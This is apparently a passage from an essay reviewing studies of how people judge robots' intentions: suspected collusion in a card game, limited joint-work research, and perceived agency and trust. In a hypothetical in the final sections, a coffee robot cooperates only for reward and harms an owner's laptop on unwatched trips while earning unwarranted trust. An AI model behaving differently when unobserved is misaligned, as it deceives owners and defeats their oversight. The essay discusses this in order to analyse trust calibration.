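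An explanation can reduce the suspicion. Lebrun and colleagues describe earlier research in which people avoided a very cheap flight because they suspected safety problems, but were more willing to buy the ticket when they learned that the seats were uncomfortable. A robot's unexplained kindness may therefore produce either error. If the coffee robot takes a long detour for no obvious reason, one owner may think it is being considerate and another may think it has a hidden motive.

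Some participants imagined that a person was controlling the robot. For each one-point rise in their suspicion of the robot, their suspicion of this imaginary controller rose by 0.96 points. This fits the view that people who judge a machine's intentions are partly judging whoever is responsible for it.

### Mistakes that look like betrayal

One piece of bad advice from a robot can make people suspect a plot. In *Scammed By Robots*, Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel (2025) had 48 people play a card game for chocolate coins with two robots that looked like desk lamps. One dealt, and the other advised the player by pressing a button to indicate the winning card. Neither could speak. For half the players, the adviser was right in all ten rounds. For the other half, it was wrong only in the last, a double-or-nothing round in which they lost all their winnings.

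Of the 24 players who lost, 18 talked about the robots' intentions in interviews afterwards, while none of the 24 players in the other group did. Sixteen of the 18 thought the adviser had plotted with the dealer, and two called it a mistake. Players who lost also rated the adviser as less warm and less competent, and had more negative attitudes to robots in general.

The wrong advice may not have been the only cause. After the final round, the two robots turned to each other and made the same celebratory gesture, which looked like collusion. The other group also kept its winnings, so the losers may have been reacting to the loss as well as to the advice. To separate these causes, the researchers would need a group that lost on bad advice but saw no celebration.

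Even without the celebration, players had some reason to be suspicious. If an honest adviser is right 90% of the time, the chance that it would be right nine times and then wrong in the tenth round is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.04, whereas a plotting adviser would do exactly that. The likelihood ratio is about 26 in favour of a plot, enough to raise a suspicion of 5% to 58%. The players were also right that somebody had planned their loss, because the researchers had scripted it, but they wrongly attributed the plan to two lamps.

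In ordinary use, a wrong recommendation will usually have an innocent cause, such as a bad sensor reading. People who see it as betrayal may try to solve the wrong problem. An owner who thinks the coffee robot went near the laptop out of spite might stop using it, when cleaning its camera would have fixed the problem.

### How little of this comes from joint work

Seven publications report experiments on these impressions, but only two put people in a room with a robot. Participants matched words to pictures in one and gambled for chocolate in the other, and the two had 65 participants in total. Three publications, with 1,324 participants, used videos or descriptions of robots. The other two used text chats with language models and included 401 people in their analyses. None involved a long job in which the person and the robot depended on each other.

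It is hard to predict how the results would change during real work. A teammate sees the robot in many more situations, some of which may show what it does when its interests differ from the person's. But if most of the work is routine, such conflicts will be rare, and a long run of smooth cooperation could strengthen the false impression.

Studies of language models may also be a limited guide to robots run by them. In a chat, a person can judge the model only by its words. A robot run by the same model also moves, so its owner can compare what it says with where it goes. A robot that spoke warmly about protecting people's belongings might seem more caring than a silent one, or it might lose more trust the first time it brushed past the laptop. An experiment could give two robots the same reward weights but different ways of speaking, then ask people to predict each robot's route. Any difference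 in the predictions would be due to speech alone.

### Does a teammate need to seem like an agent?

Designers can't just tell people to stop attributing minds to robots, because some attribution may be useful. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) argue that people are unlikely to feel part of a team with an AI partner unless they see it as at least a minimal agent, which means believing that it pursues goals, makes decisions and contributes to a shared aim rather than just producing outputs. This argument is theoretical. Their three studies, with 409 people in all, tested two questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and one on the feeling of being a team.

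The argument is plausible, and inverse planning depends on the same assumption. A person who sees a robot arm only as a moving object can't work out which cup it is reaching for, while someone who assumes it has a goal can do so and have the right ingredients ready. But the argument supports crediting the robot only with goals and choices. To coordinate with it, the owner needs to know that it is taking the cup to the far side of the table, but doesn't need to believe that it would be sorry to ruin the laptop.

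Attig and colleagues' account of teamwork also requires more than minimal agency. In genuinely shared action, each partner supports the other and sets aside personal goals that might get in the way. A robot with a fixed reward function can't set aside one of its terms out of commitment to a colleague, though it might behave as if it had, as long as cooperation also gave it the highest reward. A person who felt that the commitment was mutual would then be mistaken, and smooth cooperation could not correct the mistake. Both questionnaires measure people's experience rather than what the team achieves, so the feeling of being a team is not evidence of better results either.

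It may also be hard to make a robot seem more like an agent without affecting trust. Frazier-Young, McCurry, Zish and colleagues (2022), in *Perceived Agency Changes Performance and Moral Trust in Robots*, link perceived agency to trust in a robot's performance and morals. *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports a similar link for machines more generally. A designer who increases a robot's apparent agency to improve coordination may therefore change how much people rely on it, even though its reward weights stay the same.

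Whether that is dangerous depends on what is at stake. Suppose the coffee robot's owner is about to leave the room and could first spend a minute moving the laptop. Replacing a ruined laptop would take 1,000 minutes. A robot that shares the owner's values would never ruin it, but one that cooperates only because it gains from doing so would ruin it on 2% of unwatched trips. If the owner is 80% sure that the robot shares their values, the expected loss from leaving the laptop is 0.2 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 4 minutes, so it is worth spending a minute to move it. An owner whose confidence has risen to 99.8% after a hundred smooth trips will expect to lose only about two seconds and will leave the laptop where it is.

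An owner who wrongly suspects the robot loses only a minute per trip by moving the laptop. With these numbers, leaving it is better only when the owner is more than 95% sure. One clear unwatched trip would raise an owner's confidence from 80% to exactly 95%, and a second would raise it to about 99%.
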